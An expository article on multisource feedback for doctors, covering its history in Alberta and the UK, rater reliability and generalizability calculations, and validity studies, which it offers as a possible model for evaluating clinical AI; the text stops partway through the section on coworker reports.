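# Multisource feedback from nurses, patients and colleagues as a model for evaluating AI

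## How multisource feedback works in medicine

Multisource feedback, or 360-degree assessment, evaluates a professional through structured ratings from several groups of people who work with that person or use their services. A doctor's rater groups are usually medical colleagues (other doctors), coworkers (nurses, pharmacists, secretaries and other staff) and patients. Most schemes add a self-assessment. Regulators and hospitals use the method mainly to assess what written examinations measure badly, such as how a doctor talks with patients and behaves towards staff.

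AI systems now draft clinical notes, answer patients' questions and prepare legal documents. Professionals can check these systems by reading the output afterwards, but the nurses, patients and clients who dealt with the system might notice failures that those readers miss. Few people have tested this directly, so the case for trying it depends heavily on evidence from multisource feedback on doctors.

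### One doctor's feedback round

In 1999, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), the province's medical regulator, made its Physician Achievement Review compulsory every five years. *Assessment of physician performance in Alberta*, by Hall, Violato and colleagues, describes the procedure. The college mails a family doctor a package of questionnaires. The doctor completes a 26-question self-assessment and gives the other forms to 25 patients, 8 medical colleagues and 6 coworkers. The doctor chooses the colleagues and coworkers. In the pilot study, office staff selected patients by a fixed rule, such as every second patient from Monday morning, which left less room to pick satisfied ones. Raters mail their forms directly to a data centre.

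Each rater completes the phrase "Compared to the physicians I know, this one is" with a mark from 1 (among the worst) to 5 (among the best), or ticks "unable to assess". The centre then averages the marks. Suppose eight colleagues judge whether the doctor selects appropriate treatment. Five answer 4, two answer 5 and one is unable to assess. The mean excludes the missing answer, so it is (5 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 7, or about 4.3. This number is hard to interpret alone, so the report groups the items into domains such as clinical competence and communication, and sets the doctor's results beside the range for comparable doctors. Only the doctor and a committee of the regulator receive the report. The designers ruled out giving it to patients or health authorities, and doctors may not use it in advertising.

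*GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study* (Campbell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) reported on 1,065 doctors who tried questionnaires from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors. Each doctor named up to 20 colleagues, half of them medical, and gave a form to up to 45 consecutive patients after their consultations. The median doctor needed 49 days to gather 22 patient forms but only 8 days to gather 8 colleague forms.

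Trainees assessed with the Sheffield Peer Review Assessment Tool (SPRAT) received their results as a chart, described in Healthcare Assessment & Training's *eSPRAT Guide*. For each question, the chart shows the trainee's own rating, the assessors' mean rating and the average for the whole cohort. A bar extends two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) either side of the cohort average. The bar can run past 6, the top of the scale, because it is calculated without regard to the scale's limits. The trainee and the educational supervisor both see the chart. The trainee can find out how many assessors replied, but not which ones.

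### From industry to the medical regulators

Multisource feedback came to medicine from business, where firms had grown wary of having a single supervisor judge an employee. Esso's research company was using surveys to gather information about employees in the 1950s. Wood, Hassell and colleagues report in *A literature review of multi-source feedback systems within and without health services* (2009) that almost all the top US companies used multisource feedback routinely by the end of the 1990s. Medical educators began using it in the late 1970s for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Nurses gained a formal role later, and in 1991 Butterfield and Mazzaferri published a form on which nurses rated residents' humanistic behaviour. Wood and colleagues note that the form was practical and reliable, although not all residents liked being rated by people outside their profession.

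Canada was the first country to use the method to assess practising doctors for a regulator. The Alberta college set up a committee to do this in 1995. More than half of the 770 complaints the college received in 1998 concerned communication between doctor and patient, and the committee expected that telling doctors about such problems would prevent many complaints. The committee listed 90 attributes of good practice and decided which raters could judge each one. Twenty-eight volunteer doctors tried the resulting forms in 1996 and another 308 in 1997, before the programme launched in February 1999.

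The Medical Council of Canada, a national assessment body, later took over the programme's intellectual property and renamed the revised version MCC 360 (Streefkerk, *Many voices and one direction*, 2017). More than 8,000 people took part between 2018 and 2025. The council then closed the programme, citing its strategic priorities, though its chief executive said the programme's value "has never been in question" (Medical Council of Canada, *MCC 360 program ends; to be re-launched in Alberta as MSF360*, 2025). The Alberta college acquired the rights and brought the programme back to the province as MSF360 in April 2026 (CPSA, *MSF360*, 2026).

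In the UK, the push for multisource feedback came from revalidation, the periodic renewal of a doctor's licence, which began in 2012. The General Medical Council (GMC) wrote its own questionnaires because earlier reviews had found few existing ones that had been adequately tested.

### The questionnaires

Much of the published research concerns the Alberta forms and SPRAT, which UK paediatricians were the first to use. SPRAT has a short form for junior doctors, the mini-PAT. Salmon and Pugsley (2017), in *The mini-PAT as a multi-source feedback tool for trainees*, report that its developers removed nine SPRAT questions that did not match the curriculum for newly qualified doctors and added one on probity and health. The removed questions included ones on leadership and managing complex patients. Trainees in child psychiatry are now assessed with the mini-PAT too, and Salmon and Pugsley object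 that these trainees need those skills.

| Instrument | Raters (questions per form) | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Physician Achievement Review, 1999 | Patients (44), medical colleagues (26), coworkers (17), self (26) | 1–5, against other doctors the rater knows |
| SPRAT | Medical colleagues and coworkers on one form (24), self | 1–6, with 4 as satisfactory |
| mini-PAT | Medical colleagues and coworkers on one form (16), self | 1–6, with 4 as the standard expected at that stage of training |
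| GMC patient questionnaire | Patients (9 core items, 2 yes/no items) | 1–5, "poor" to "very good" or "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
| GMC colleague questionnaire | Medical colleagues and coworkers on one form (18 core items, 1 yes/no item) | As for patients |

Raters have a different task on each scale. On the Alberta scale, they rank the doctor against other doctors they know. On the mini-PAT, they need to know what a trainee at that stage should be able to do, and Salmon and Pugsley point out that raters who are not doctors often lack that knowledge. The GMC forms include no explicit comparison.

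On the GMC patient form, patients rate the doctor on politeness, listening, explaining the condition and its treatment, and involving them in decisions. They also say whether they think the doctor is honest and will keep their information confidential, and whether they would be happy to see the doctor again. Colleagues rate diagnosis, prescribing, record keeping and awareness of one's own limits, among other things, and finish by answering yes or no to "This doctor is fit to practise medicine". The Alberta items are more concrete. Patients judged whether the doctor had told them about side effects and whether they could reach a doctor by phone after hours, while coworkers judged whether the doctor respected their knowledge and wrote prescriptions clearly.

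### Why the groups answer different questions

The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada (2018) says that whoever writes a questionnaire should first ask which behaviours peers, coworkers or patients can realistically observe. A pharmacist, for example, can judge a doctor's handwriting from having to decipher the prescriptions. Patients are not well placed to judge whether a drug was the right one, and designers of these schemes do not generally expect them to assess clinical expertise.

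Raters can choose "don't know" when the designer has given them an item they can't judge, and how often they choose it shows roughly what each group can observe. In the GMC survey, between 1% and 28% of colleagues chose it, depending on the item. Managers and administrators chose it most, and Campbell and colleagues concluded that these raters were unable, rather than unwilling, to judge. In *Assessing anaesthesiology and intensive care specialty physicians*, Carenzo, Cena and colleagues (2021) gave the same 17 items to the medical colleagues and coworkers of 64 residents in Novara, Italy, so the two groups can be compared directly. They found that 13.5% of coworkers were unable to assess the resident's ability to diagnose, against 0.8% of doctors. For taking the lead when needed, the figures were 22.1% and 6.4%. For communicating with patients, they were 3.2% and 3.5%, so coworkers felt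 about as able to judge as doctors did.

This safeguard is imperfect, though. More than 86% of the Novara coworkers gave a mark for diagnosis, but their willingness to rate it doesn't show that they were competent to judge it. The GMC patient form also includes an item on "assessing your condition", on which patients can only report an impression. The Medical Council of Canada was stricter and left medical expertise out of MCC 360 for every group of raters, including doctors. Its *Frequently asked questions for MCC 360* explains that doctors seldom watch one another practise, so the doctor being rated may not find such ratings credible and will not act on them. Reviews of charts, prescribing and outcomes are better ways to assess medical expertise.

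Different groups can also rate the same doctor differently. In the GMC survey, 18 doctors had unusually low overall scores from colleagues only, 14 from patients only, and one from both. Some of this divergence may be noise, because some doctors will score lowest in any set of ratings, but it is a reason not to substitute one group's ratings for another's.

### Feedback for learning and feedback for a licence

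The same ratings can be used formatively, to help the doctor learn, or summatively, to inform a decision such as whether a trainee may progress or a doctor may keep a licence. The purpose affects how much harm a false alarm can do. Wood and colleagues argue that the diagnosis must be certain if a low score brings a serious setback, but that if it brings skilled feedback and a closer look, the worst result is some embarrassment and wasted time.

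Most schemes are more formative than summative. Alberta kept its review separate from licensing and discipline, but it did follow up on low scores. *Family physician practice visits arising from the Alberta Physician Achievement Review* (Lewkonia, Flook and colleagues, 2013) reports that the college flagged about 20% of family doctors, those with a summary rating below 4.0 out of 5 or in the bottom tenth of their peer group. A committee member telephoned each of them, and 2% to 4% of doctors went on to further assessment, usually including a practice visit. Campbell and colleagues advised the GMC to use its questionnaires mainly for formative purposes for the first two or three years, and suggested telling doctors when they scored more than two standard deviations below the mean on an item.

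Designers also disagree about whether doctors should see how they compare with others. Advocates want comparisons to give context to a doctor's average score. The Medical Council of Canada replied that most doctors score well, so singling out the bottom 10% is probably meaningless and may distress doctors over things that aren't problems. MCC 360 reports therefore showed doctors their own stronger and weaker areas, by rater group, without ranking them against others.

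As of 2026 the UK has the firmest general requirement. Under the GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation*, doctors must collect six kinds of evidence and discuss them at appraisal, including feedback from colleagues and from patients. NHS England's *Colleague and patient feedback* gives the interval for both as once in each five-year cycle. Doctors choose their own colleague raters, but they must choose impartially, include people who are not doctors and explain the choice if the appraiser asks. The questionnaires should be anonymous where possible and run by an independent body. The GMC tells doctors not to collect patients' responses themselves. It also distinguishes this solicited feedback from unsolicited feedback, such as a letter, which doctors should consider every year. A senior doctor then weighs the whole file and makes a recommendation on the licence. According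 to MDDUS's *GMC updates revalidation guidance to address concerns* (2018), the GMC says this is not a "pass or fail" exercise. No single score decides the recommendation, but a doctor who never collects the feedback has a gap in the evidence for revalidation.

Canada has no national equivalent. According to *What is MSF360?*, from the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta, doctors in that province must take part if the college selects them, which it does partly at random and partly based on their answers to questions at annual renewal. They receive no comparison with peers, and a trained physician facilitator goes through the results with them in a one-hour call. In British Columbia, PRA-BC uses the method when assessing whether doctors who trained abroad are ready to practise in the province. For each assessment, it asks for at least 11 forms from patients, 4 from medical colleagues,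 4 from other health professionals and 1 from administrative staff.

In the United States, multisource feedback is used mostly in residency training. The body that accredits residencies has long required programmes to use several kinds of evaluator, but has not prescribed a single questionnaire. CORD, an association of emergency-medicine residency directors, cited a review of 43 studies in which 74% of the instruments used ratings from coworkers and 53% used ratings from patients or their families.

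### Expert review and the live encounter

In expert review of AI, qualified professionals judge a system's outputs, usually from transcripts or records rather than by observing live encounters. Medicine has long reviewed doctors in a similar way. In Ontario, a trained assessor from the same specialty spends half a day reading a sample of a doctor's patient records, interviewing the doctor and writing a report. About 1,700 of the province's 30,000 practising doctors go through this each year, and 93% needed no follow-up in 2016, according to *Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane's validity framework*. The assessor can check a diagnosis against the test results, which few patients could do, but does not see the doctor treating patients and has records that contain only what their author entered.

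A transcript of an AI conversation records more than a chart because it includes every word, but it may not show whether the patient understood the advice or was too frightened to ask a second question. It also doesn't show a nurse quietly correcting the same error for the tenth time that month, or an accurate alert that came after the decision. Video would capture some of this, but not what people learn from working alongside the system for weeks. *Remote assessment via video evaluation (RAVVE)* describes a pilot in which doctors adapted Alberta's colleague questionnaire so that peers could rate recorded patient encounters.

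People present when a clinical AI is used may notice things that a reviewer of transcripts cannot, but so far this is an inference from how doctors work. It is also unclear whether a questionnaire would capture what they notice. Applying multisource feedback to AI has at least one obvious difficulty, which is that a nurse who rates a doctor against "the physicians I know" has dozens to draw on but may have worked with only one AI system.

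## How many raters a reliable score needs

A doctor's average score depends partly on which patients and nurses fill in the forms. Anyone comparing doctors needs to know how much the average would change with different raters. Adding raters reduces this variation, but researchers disagree about how many are enough. To reach the same standard with patients alone, one team says 11 are needed and another says 34. Researchers disagree partly because they use "reliability" for three different properties.

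### Agreement among questions, over time and among raters

Researchers most often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the questions on a form go together. If raters who mark a doctor highly for listening also tend to give high marks for explaining and politeness, alpha is close to 1. For a form with m questions,

α = m / (m − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score),

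where variance is the square of the standard deviation.

Two nurses might each rate two doctors on a ten-question form. Nurse A gives Dr Jones 5 on every question and Dr Smith 3 on every question. Nurse B does the reverse. All ten answers match on each of the four forms, so alpha across them is exactly 1. Yet the nurses disagree completely, and both doctors average 4. An alpha above 0.90 therefore doesn't show whether two nurses agree.

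Alpha also rises with the number of questions on a form. Campbell and colleagues found an alpha of 0.938 for the 18 core questions on the GMC colleague form and 0.865 for the 9 on the patient form. These values correspond to similar average correlations between questions, about 0.46 and 0.42, so most of the colleague form's advantage comes from having twice as many questions.

Test-retest reliability is stability over time. In the GMC study, some patients and colleagues filled in the same form twice, about two weeks apart. Their overall scores matched closely, with intraclass correlations (where 1 means identical answers) of 0.834 for patients and 0.851 for colleagues. Answers to single questions were less stable, especially colleagues' answers about the doctor's honesty, confidentiality and health, at 0.45 to 0.60. But this method compares each rater only with himself or herself, so it can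 miss a lasting bias, such as that of a nurse who unfairly dislikes a doctor and will probably still do so two weeks later.

The third property is agreement among raters, which researchers usually express as the generalizability coefficient, G. G is the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between the doctors, and it can be far lower than alpha on the same forms. Hennel, Subotic and colleagues (2020), in *A german-language competency-based multisource feedback instrument for residents*, studied 47 residents at the University Children's Hospital in Zurich, each rated by about 12 doctors and nurses trained to use the form. Alpha was 0.933, above the 0.90 that Al Alawi, Al Ansari and colleagues (2013), in *Multisource feedback to assess pediatric practice*, expect of such instruments, but G was only 0.60. When 32 of the residents were rated again, alpha rose slightly,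 to 0.951, while G rose to 0.80.

### How reliability grows with the number of raters

The score one rater gives a doctor is the doctor's true score, meaning the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, plus the rater's departure from that average. The departure might come from general harshness, a bad mood or one unpleasant encounter. Most raters in these schemes rate only one doctor, so nobody can tell a harsh rater from a fair one who saw the doctor on a bad day, and both count as error.

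Let V<sub>d</sub> be the variance of true scores between doctors, and V<sub>e</sub> the variance of single raters' departures. When n raters' scores are averaged, the true score stays the same but the departures partly cancel. If the raters answer independently, the variance of the error falls to V<sub>e</sub>/n. The doctors' averages then have a total variance of V<sub>d</sub> + V<sub>e</sub>/n, and the share that reflects real differences is

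G(n) = V<sub>d</sub> / (V<sub>d</sub> + V<sub>e</sub>/n).

Multiplying top and bottom by n and dividing both by V<sub>d</sub> gives

G(n) = n / (n + k), where k = V<sub>e</sub> / V<sub>d</sub>.

G reaches 0.50 with k raters. If G is known for n raters, then k = n(1 − G)/G, and k can be used to work out G for any other number of raters. A G of 0.70 takes about 2.3 times k raters, 0.80 takes 4 times k and 0.90 takes 9 times k. G is also the expected correlation between the doctors' averages from one set of n raters and their averages from a new set of n.

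The formula assumes that raters judge independently. If the nurses on a ward have discussed a doctor and share one opinion, ten of their forms carry less information than ten separate judgements, and the formula will overestimate the score's reliability.

### What the GMC figures imply

Campbell and colleagues calculated that G passes 0.70 with 34 patient forms or 15 colleague forms. This makes k 34 × 0.30 / 0.70, or about 14.6, for patients and about 6.4 for colleagues. A single patient's form has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 14.6), or 0.06, and a single colleague's form 0.13. A G of 0.80 would take about 59 patients or 26 colleagues. No doctor in the study could have reached 0.80 with either group, because each had at most 45 patient forms and 20 colleagues. Even 0.70 was hard to reach with patients. Of the 1,065 doctors, only 532 had at least 35 patient forms returned, while 804 had at least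 15 colleague forms.

The 0.70 threshold is a convention, and researchers set it differently for different purposes. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios*, which compared how US doctors practise, treated values from 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable and values above 0.7 as high. A more practical check is to estimate how far a doctor's average might be from the true score. The standard error is the standard deviation of doctors' scores multiplied by √(1 − G), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

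Campbell, Roberts and colleagues give the standard deviations for the same survey in *Factors associated with variability in the assessment of UK doctors’ professionalism*. The 780 doctors with enough patient forms had a mean score of 4.80 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With G at 0.70, the standard error is 0.12 × √0.30, or about 0.066, and the margin is 0.13 points, which is wider than the standard deviation. A doctor who scores 4.80 might have a true score anywhere from 4.67 to 4.93, and if scores followed a bell curve, about 70% of doctors would fall in that range. For colleagues, the mean was 4.63, the standard deviation 0.19 and the margin about 0.21.

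A G of 0.70 is thus enough to tell the top of the ranking from the bottom, but not to rank the doctors in the middle. The margin is also an average across doctors, and it is probably too small for those who score low. A doctor can average 4.95 only if nearly every patient gives top marks, but patients can disagree widely about a doctor who averages 4.3. In *Multisource Feedback in Evaluating the Performance of Doctors*, the journal report of the survey, Wright, Richards and colleagues (2012) accepted the forms for feedback within an appraisal but advised against using the scores alone to inform decisions about a doctor's fitness to practise.

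### Why other studies ask for fewer raters

The review of 43 studies that CORD cited found that 8 medical colleagues, 8 coworkers and 25 patients were needed for an alpha of at least 0.90 and a G of at least 0.80. Designers of new schemes have adopted these numbers. Carenzo and colleagues asked the Novara residents for 8 forms from each professional group, but cut the number of patient forms from 25 to 12 because the residents expected these to be hard to collect. If raters in Novara behaved like those in the GMC survey, 8 colleagues would give a G of 0.55 and 12 patients a G of 0.45. Even 25 patients would give only 0.63.

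The review's numbers are weak evidence of the minimum number of raters needed. Alpha can't show how many raters a doctor needs. The Alberta college launched its programme with 8 medical colleague forms and 25 patient forms, and 13 of the 43 studies concerned that programme. Good results with 25 patient forms show that 25 were enough, but not that 15 would have been too few. Al Alawi and colleagues report G values for Canadian paediatricians of 0.78 with 8 medical colleagues, 0.85 with 8 coworkers and 0.87 with 25 patients. On those figures, k for patients is only 3.7, so 9 patients would have been enough for a G of 0.70. The gap between the Canadian and British results is therefore much wider than a comparison of 25 patients with 34 suggests.

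The lowest estimates come from the Netherlands. Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance*, studied 146 hospital doctors and concluded that 5 medical colleagues, 5 coworkers and 11 patients are enough for a reliability of 0.70. They calculated these numbers by assuming that the number of raters needed rises in proportion to the reliability coefficient, so that going from 0.70 to 0.80 takes one more patient. Under the formula above, it takes about 70% more patients.

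They also seem to have based their numbers on the wrong kind of reliability. Their doctors had an average of 15 patient forms each, and alpha was about 0.95. Multiplying 15 by 0.70 / 0.95 gives 11, and the same calculation gives 5 for medical colleagues and 5 for coworkers. If they reached their numbers this way, the numbers reflect agreement among questions rather than among raters. The paper also reports the true and residual variances for each group, which are enough to calculate how many raters are needed. A G of 0.70 would require 17 medical colleagues, 7 coworkers and 27 patients. Eleven patients would give a G of only 0.49.

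The table makes the studies comparable. Campbell and colleagues published the figures of 34 and 15 raters, and Hennel and colleagues published those of 7 and 12. The other numbers of raters come from the formula.

| Study | Rater group | k | Reliability of one rater | Raters for G = 0.70 | Raters for G = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, UK | Patients | 14.6 | 0.06 | 34 | 59 |
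| | Medical colleagues and coworkers together | 6.4 | 0.13 | 15 | 26 |
| Overeem and colleagues, Netherlands | Patients | 11.5 | 0.08 | 27 | 47 |
| | Medical colleagues | 7.0 | 0.13 | 17 | 28 |
| | Coworkers | 2.8 | 0.26 | 7 | 12 |
| Al Alawi and colleagues, Canadian paediatricians | Patients | 3.7 | 0.21 | 9 | 15 |
| | Medical colleagues | 2.3 | 0.31 | 6 | 10 |
| | Coworkers | 1.4 | 0.41 | 4 | 6 |
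| Hennel and colleagues, Switzerland | Doctors and nurses, first round | 7.7 | 0.12 | 18 | 31 |
| | Doctors and nurses, second round | 3.1 | 0.25 | 7 | 12 |

In both studies that report the groups separately, a form from a coworker (a nurse, secretary or other staff member) gives a more reliable score than one from a medical colleague or patient. In the Dutch study, coworkers were more reliable than medical colleagues because they saw bigger differences between doctors. The true variance between doctors was 0.16 in coworkers' ratings and only 0.06 in medical colleagues', while the variance around the true score was similar (0.45 for coworkers and 0.42 for medical colleagues).

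Some of the remaining variation comes from how researchers calculate G. In *Assessing the professional performance of UK doctors*, Campbell, Richards and colleagues describe an earlier GMC pilot with 541 doctors, which led to targets of 22 patients and 8 colleagues. The later study raised these to 34 and 15. Campbell and colleagues attribute the increase to everyday working conditions, untrained raters and a more conservative calculation of G. On the newer figures, the old target of 22 patients would give a G of only 0.60.

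Lack of training may matter less than this suggests. The Zurich raters had been trained, and in the first round they were no more reliable than the untrained British ones. Hennel and colleagues attribute the improvement in the second round to experience with the form, but their variances don't show raters agreeing more closely. The error variance of a single rater rose from about 0.25 to 0.29, while the true variance between residents nearly tripled, from 0.032 to 0.093. Experienced raters may have become more willing to separate strong residents from weak ones, or the 32 residents in the second round may have differed more.

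Who takes part could also affect how many raters are needed. Only 43% of the doctors invited to the GMC survey agreed to take part, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed part of the range of performance. If the weakest doctors stayed away, those who remained would be more alike, and it would take more raters to tell them apart. Alberta's programme was compulsory, which may help to explain why Canada needed fewer raters. This is hard to check because the British doctors who declined have no scores.

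A scheme can also accept fewer raters if it only checks whether a doctor meets a fixed standard. On SPRAT, the standard is 4 out of 6. Al Alawi and colleagues explain that its developers chose 8 raters because that number keeps the standard error at or below 0.40. Senior trainees averaged about 5.2, so even an error of that size leaves a typical trainee safely above 4. But the standard deviation between trainees was only about 0.34, so the same error would make a ranking nearly worthless. Overeem and colleagues made a similar check and found that none of their doctors scored below 6 on a nine-point scale. Alberta used both kinds of rule when it flagged family doctors who scored below 4.0 or came in the bottom tenth of their peers. Eight raters may be enough to apply a fixed cutoff, at least for doctors well away from it, but too few to identify the bottom tenth.

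### Adding occasions and combining groups

Collecting all the forms at once leaves a source of error that more raters can't remove. A resident may have an unusually hard month, or a placement that doesn't suit them, and everyone who rates the resident then will be influenced by it. If V<sub>o</sub> is the variance between occasions and t is the number of occasions, the formula becomes

G = V<sub>d</sub> / (V<sub>d</sub> + V<sub>o</sub>/t + V<sub>e</sub>/(nt)).

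Raising n shrinks only the last term, while raising t shrinks both.

In *The Reliability of Multisource Feedback in Competency-Based Assessment Programs*, Moonen-van Loon, Overeem and colleagues (2015) measured how reliability depends on the number of raters, using 586 feedback rounds for 428 residents, with 5,020 raters. They reached a reliability of 0.80 with two rounds of at least 10 doctors and 10 non-doctors, or with three rounds of 5 and 5. Spreading the feedback over three rounds therefore takes 30 forms instead of 40. They advised treating scores from a single round with caution, though they thought every round could still help a resident learn. On the UK's five-year cycle, a second round would come years after the first.

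Adding a rater group doesn't always make a score more reliable. The residents in this study were rated on roles including Scholar (learning and teaching) and Health Advocate (promoting the health of patients and communities). Non-doctors' scores for both roles lowered the reliability of the combined result, as did doctors' scores for Health Advocate. Raters who seldom see a behaviour mostly add noise when they score it.

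An average across groups is also harder to interpret, because the groups don't rank doctors in the same order. In the Dutch study, medical colleagues' scores correlated at 0.35 with coworkers' and 0.21 with patients', while coworkers' and patients' scores correlated at 0.22. Noise in each average lowers these correlations. Dividing each one by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities corrects for this and gives roughly 0.6, 0.4 and 0.35. The groups agree more closely than they appear to from the raw correlations, but they are still partly judging different things, so thirty patients and ten nurses can't be treated as forty raters of the same quality.

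Other workplace assessments of doctors also need repeated judgements. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* describes a Swiss analysis of 3,936 assessments in which supervisors judged how far they could trust a trainee with a specific task. Getting G above 0.7 required at least 12 assessments, spread over three kinds of task and four supervisors.

### When nearly everyone scores near the top

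G can be low even when raters largely agree. The GMC figures imply that the doctors' true patient scores had a standard deviation of about 0.10, and that a single patient's score typically differed from the doctor's true score by about 0.38, which is close agreement on a five-point scale. G is low because the doctors' scores are even closer together than the patients' opinions of any one doctor. Fewer than 1% of answers on the core questions were less than satisfactory, and most were "good" or "very good".

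The effect on the number of raters is large. Suppose the same patients rated doctors whose true scores were spread twice as widely, with no change in the noise. V<sub>d</sub> would be four times as large, k would fall from 14.6 to 3.6, and 9 patients would do the work of 34. The difference between the GMC's two groups has the same cause. A single colleague's score was about as noisy as a patient's, with a standard deviation of 0.41, but colleagues spread the doctors out more, with true scores varying by about 0.16. (With a single AI system rated on its own there is no spread at all, so G can't be calculated.)

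Raters may score nearly everyone highly because nearly everyone is good, or because the raters are lenient. Either way, the form can't distinguish between doctors who all get top marks. *Patient-Centered Fertility Care in Kazakhstan* describes an extreme case, a survey in which almost four in five patients gave their care the highest possible score, leaving little room to distinguish good care from excellent care.

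A better question can reduce the number of raters needed. In *Evaluating patient-reported outcome measures in Peru*, patients reported whether they were satisfied with a health facility and whether they would recommend it. Differences between facilities explained 10.8% of the variation in satisfaction and 25.9% of the variation in recommendation, so a facility needed 20 patients to reach a reliability of 0.70 on satisfaction but only 7 on recommendation. These results are for facilities rather than doctors.

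Designers can also change the scale. The GMC researchers found that their answer options were a poor match for the doctors taking part, and that "less than satisfactory" was particularly troublesome. Hennel and colleagues put the borderline mark second from the bottom and used the three marks above it for residents who met or exceeded expectations. Their residents averaged about 3.4 out of 5. This scale alone didn't make the scores reliable, since G was only 0.60 in the first round.

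The problem is worst on some questions about professional conduct. Wright and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 colleague answers on whether a doctor respects patient confidentiality. They found no statistically significant tendency for answers about the same doctor to be alike, though they found one on all 17 other core questions. Nearly every colleague answered favourably about confidentiality, whichever doctor they were rating.

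## Whether the ratings find doctors with real problems

A doctor's score can be consistent across sets of raters and still be a poor guide to whether that doctor is safe. To check the scores, researchers need outside evidence of which doctors have real problems. They can then calculate a rating scheme's sensitivity, the share of doctors with real problems whom it flags, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged doctors who have real problems. Nobody has a complete list of doctors with problems, so researchers use stand-ins such as referrals, lawsuits, surgical complications and the findings of visiting assessors.

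### Doctors already under suspicion

The UK's National Clinical Assessment Service assessed doctors whom employers or other bodies had referred over possible poor performance. Archer and McAvoy (2011), in *Factors that might undermine the validity of patient and multi-source feedback*, collected ratings of these doctors on established colleague and patient questionnaires and compared them with an earlier study's ratings of other doctors. The referred doctors named some of the colleague raters and the referring bodies named others, so the ratings from the two groups could also be compared.

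Colleagues rated the referred doctors significantly lower than the comparison group, and scored 19 of them (28% of about 68 doctors) as less than satisfactory. The figure rose to 50% when only raters named by the referring body were counted. Patients rated just one doctor below average, and did not rate the referred doctors as a group significantly lower than the comparison group. ("Below average" presumably means below a fixed point on the scale, since many doctors in any group fall below the group's own average.) Archer and McAvoy concluded that their results challenge the validity of patient feedback in its current form.

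The 28% is only a rough estimate of sensitivity, because a referral isn't proof of a problem. Some of these doctors may have been performing adequately, or may have had a weakness that colleagues don't see, so the true sensitivity could be higher. It could also be lower in routine use, because referred doctors are probably more conspicuous than most doctors with problems, and some of their colleagues may have known about the referral when they filled in the form. Even without these problems, the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 40%.

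The 50% is even harder to interpret. By the time a body refers a doctor, it already suspects a problem, and it may name raters who share that suspicion or who complained in the first place. The doctors may have named friends. Either would produce the gap, and Archer and McAvoy found that the demographic information they had collected did not explain it. Some independent evidence suggests that doctors choose kind raters. *An Investigation into the use of multi-source feedback (MSF)* (2014) found that trainees' clinical supervisors scored them more harshly than the assessors the trainees had picked themselves, though supervisors may just have higher standards.

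A better test would have a neutral party choose the raters for both referred and ordinary doctors. If ordinary doctors also began to score below satisfactory, the rise from 28% to 50% would partly reflect harsher raters, and the scheme would be no better at telling the two groups apart.

### Visits to flagged doctors in Alberta

Alberta's programme, by contrast, began with doctors who had scored badly and sent a trained doctor to visit their practices. Lewkonia and colleagues analysed the reports of visits to 51 family doctors in 2010 and 2011. The visitor inspected the office, audited 20 randomly chosen patient records and discussed cases with the doctor. Visitors knew that the programme had selected the practice, but they did not see the ratings beforehand, so the scores could not lead them to look for a particular fault.

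The visits revealed problems with medical records in 90% of the practices, with treatment in 88% and with the assessment of patients in 76%. Some doctors had reached diagnoses on incomplete evidence or prescribed antibiotics without enough justification. Forty of the 51 doctors (78%) made changes that the college confirmed. The other 11 had minor deficiencies, usually in record keeping. Medical colleagues had given these doctors low marks for clinical competence, so the findings from the visits were broadly consistent with the ratings.

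The college did not visit a comparison group of doctors with ordinary scores, so it is unclear how well the ratings identify doctors with real problems. Incomplete records are common, and visitors might have found them at almost any practice. While developing the visits, the college sent visitors to ten doctors rated above the 90th percentile, and the visitors generally found excellent record keeping. This suggests a real difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated doctors, but most doctors are in neither group.

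The 78% is also not the positive predictive value of a flag, because only 10% to 20% of flagged doctors went on to further assessment. If 78% of these needed to make changes, the programme confirmed a need for change in roughly 8% to 16% of flagged doctors. The true share may be higher, since nobody visited the rest.

Patients rated the 51 doctors higher than medical colleagues did. Average scores ranged from 4.37 to 4.55 out of 5 in the three patient domains, and from 3.69 to 3.82 among medical colleagues. This difference resembles Archer and McAvoy's result, but it is partly due to how the doctors were selected. Because medical colleagues' scores contributed most to the flags, a group of flagged doctors will have low colleague scores whatever their patients think.

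### Surgeons' reviews and malpractice claims

Janaka Lagoo and colleagues (2019) compared surgeons' 360-degree reviews with their malpractice claims. Lagoo describes the study in *Surgeons Behaving Badly and What that Means for Malpractice and Patient Care*, from CRICO, the insurer that supplied the claims data. Four academic surgery departments in the Boston area reviewed 385 surgeons in 2012 and 2013, and the researchers could match the reviews of 264 of them to claims from 2000 to 2015. Of these 264 surgeons, 48% had at least one claim, and at least one had eight.

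Surgeons whose reviewers said they snapped at others when frustrated, or talked down to people, were more likely to have malpractice claims. Those described as open to feedback and respectful of every member of the team were less likely to have them. On several questions, surgeons who scored in the bottom tenth were more likely to have at least one claim. The researchers tested 23 questions, so about one might have reached statistical significance by chance, but several did.

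It is hard to call this a prediction, because the claims from 2000 to 2011, 12 of the 16 years covered, came before the reviews. A lawsuit might make a surgeon irritable, or colleagues who know about it might give the surgeon lower ratings. The researchers knew the surgeons' subspecialties but had no other demographic information, so they could not adjust for age, and older surgeons have had more years in which to be sued. They also did not know how any claim ended. Almost half of the group had a claim, so having one is weak evidence that a surgeon is dangerous.

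### Reports that nobody asked for

The reviews and questionnaires described so far collect solicited ratings, meaning ratings that someone asked for. Hospitals also receive unsolicited reports, which coworkers or patients file because something went wrong. In *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (2019), Cooper, Spain and colleagues tested whether coworkers' reports are related to patient harm. They studied 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at two US academic medical centres. For each operation, they counted the reports that coworkers had filed about the surgeon in the previous 36 months and recorded any complications within 30 days after surgery. The coworkers included nurses, doctors from other services and other staff.

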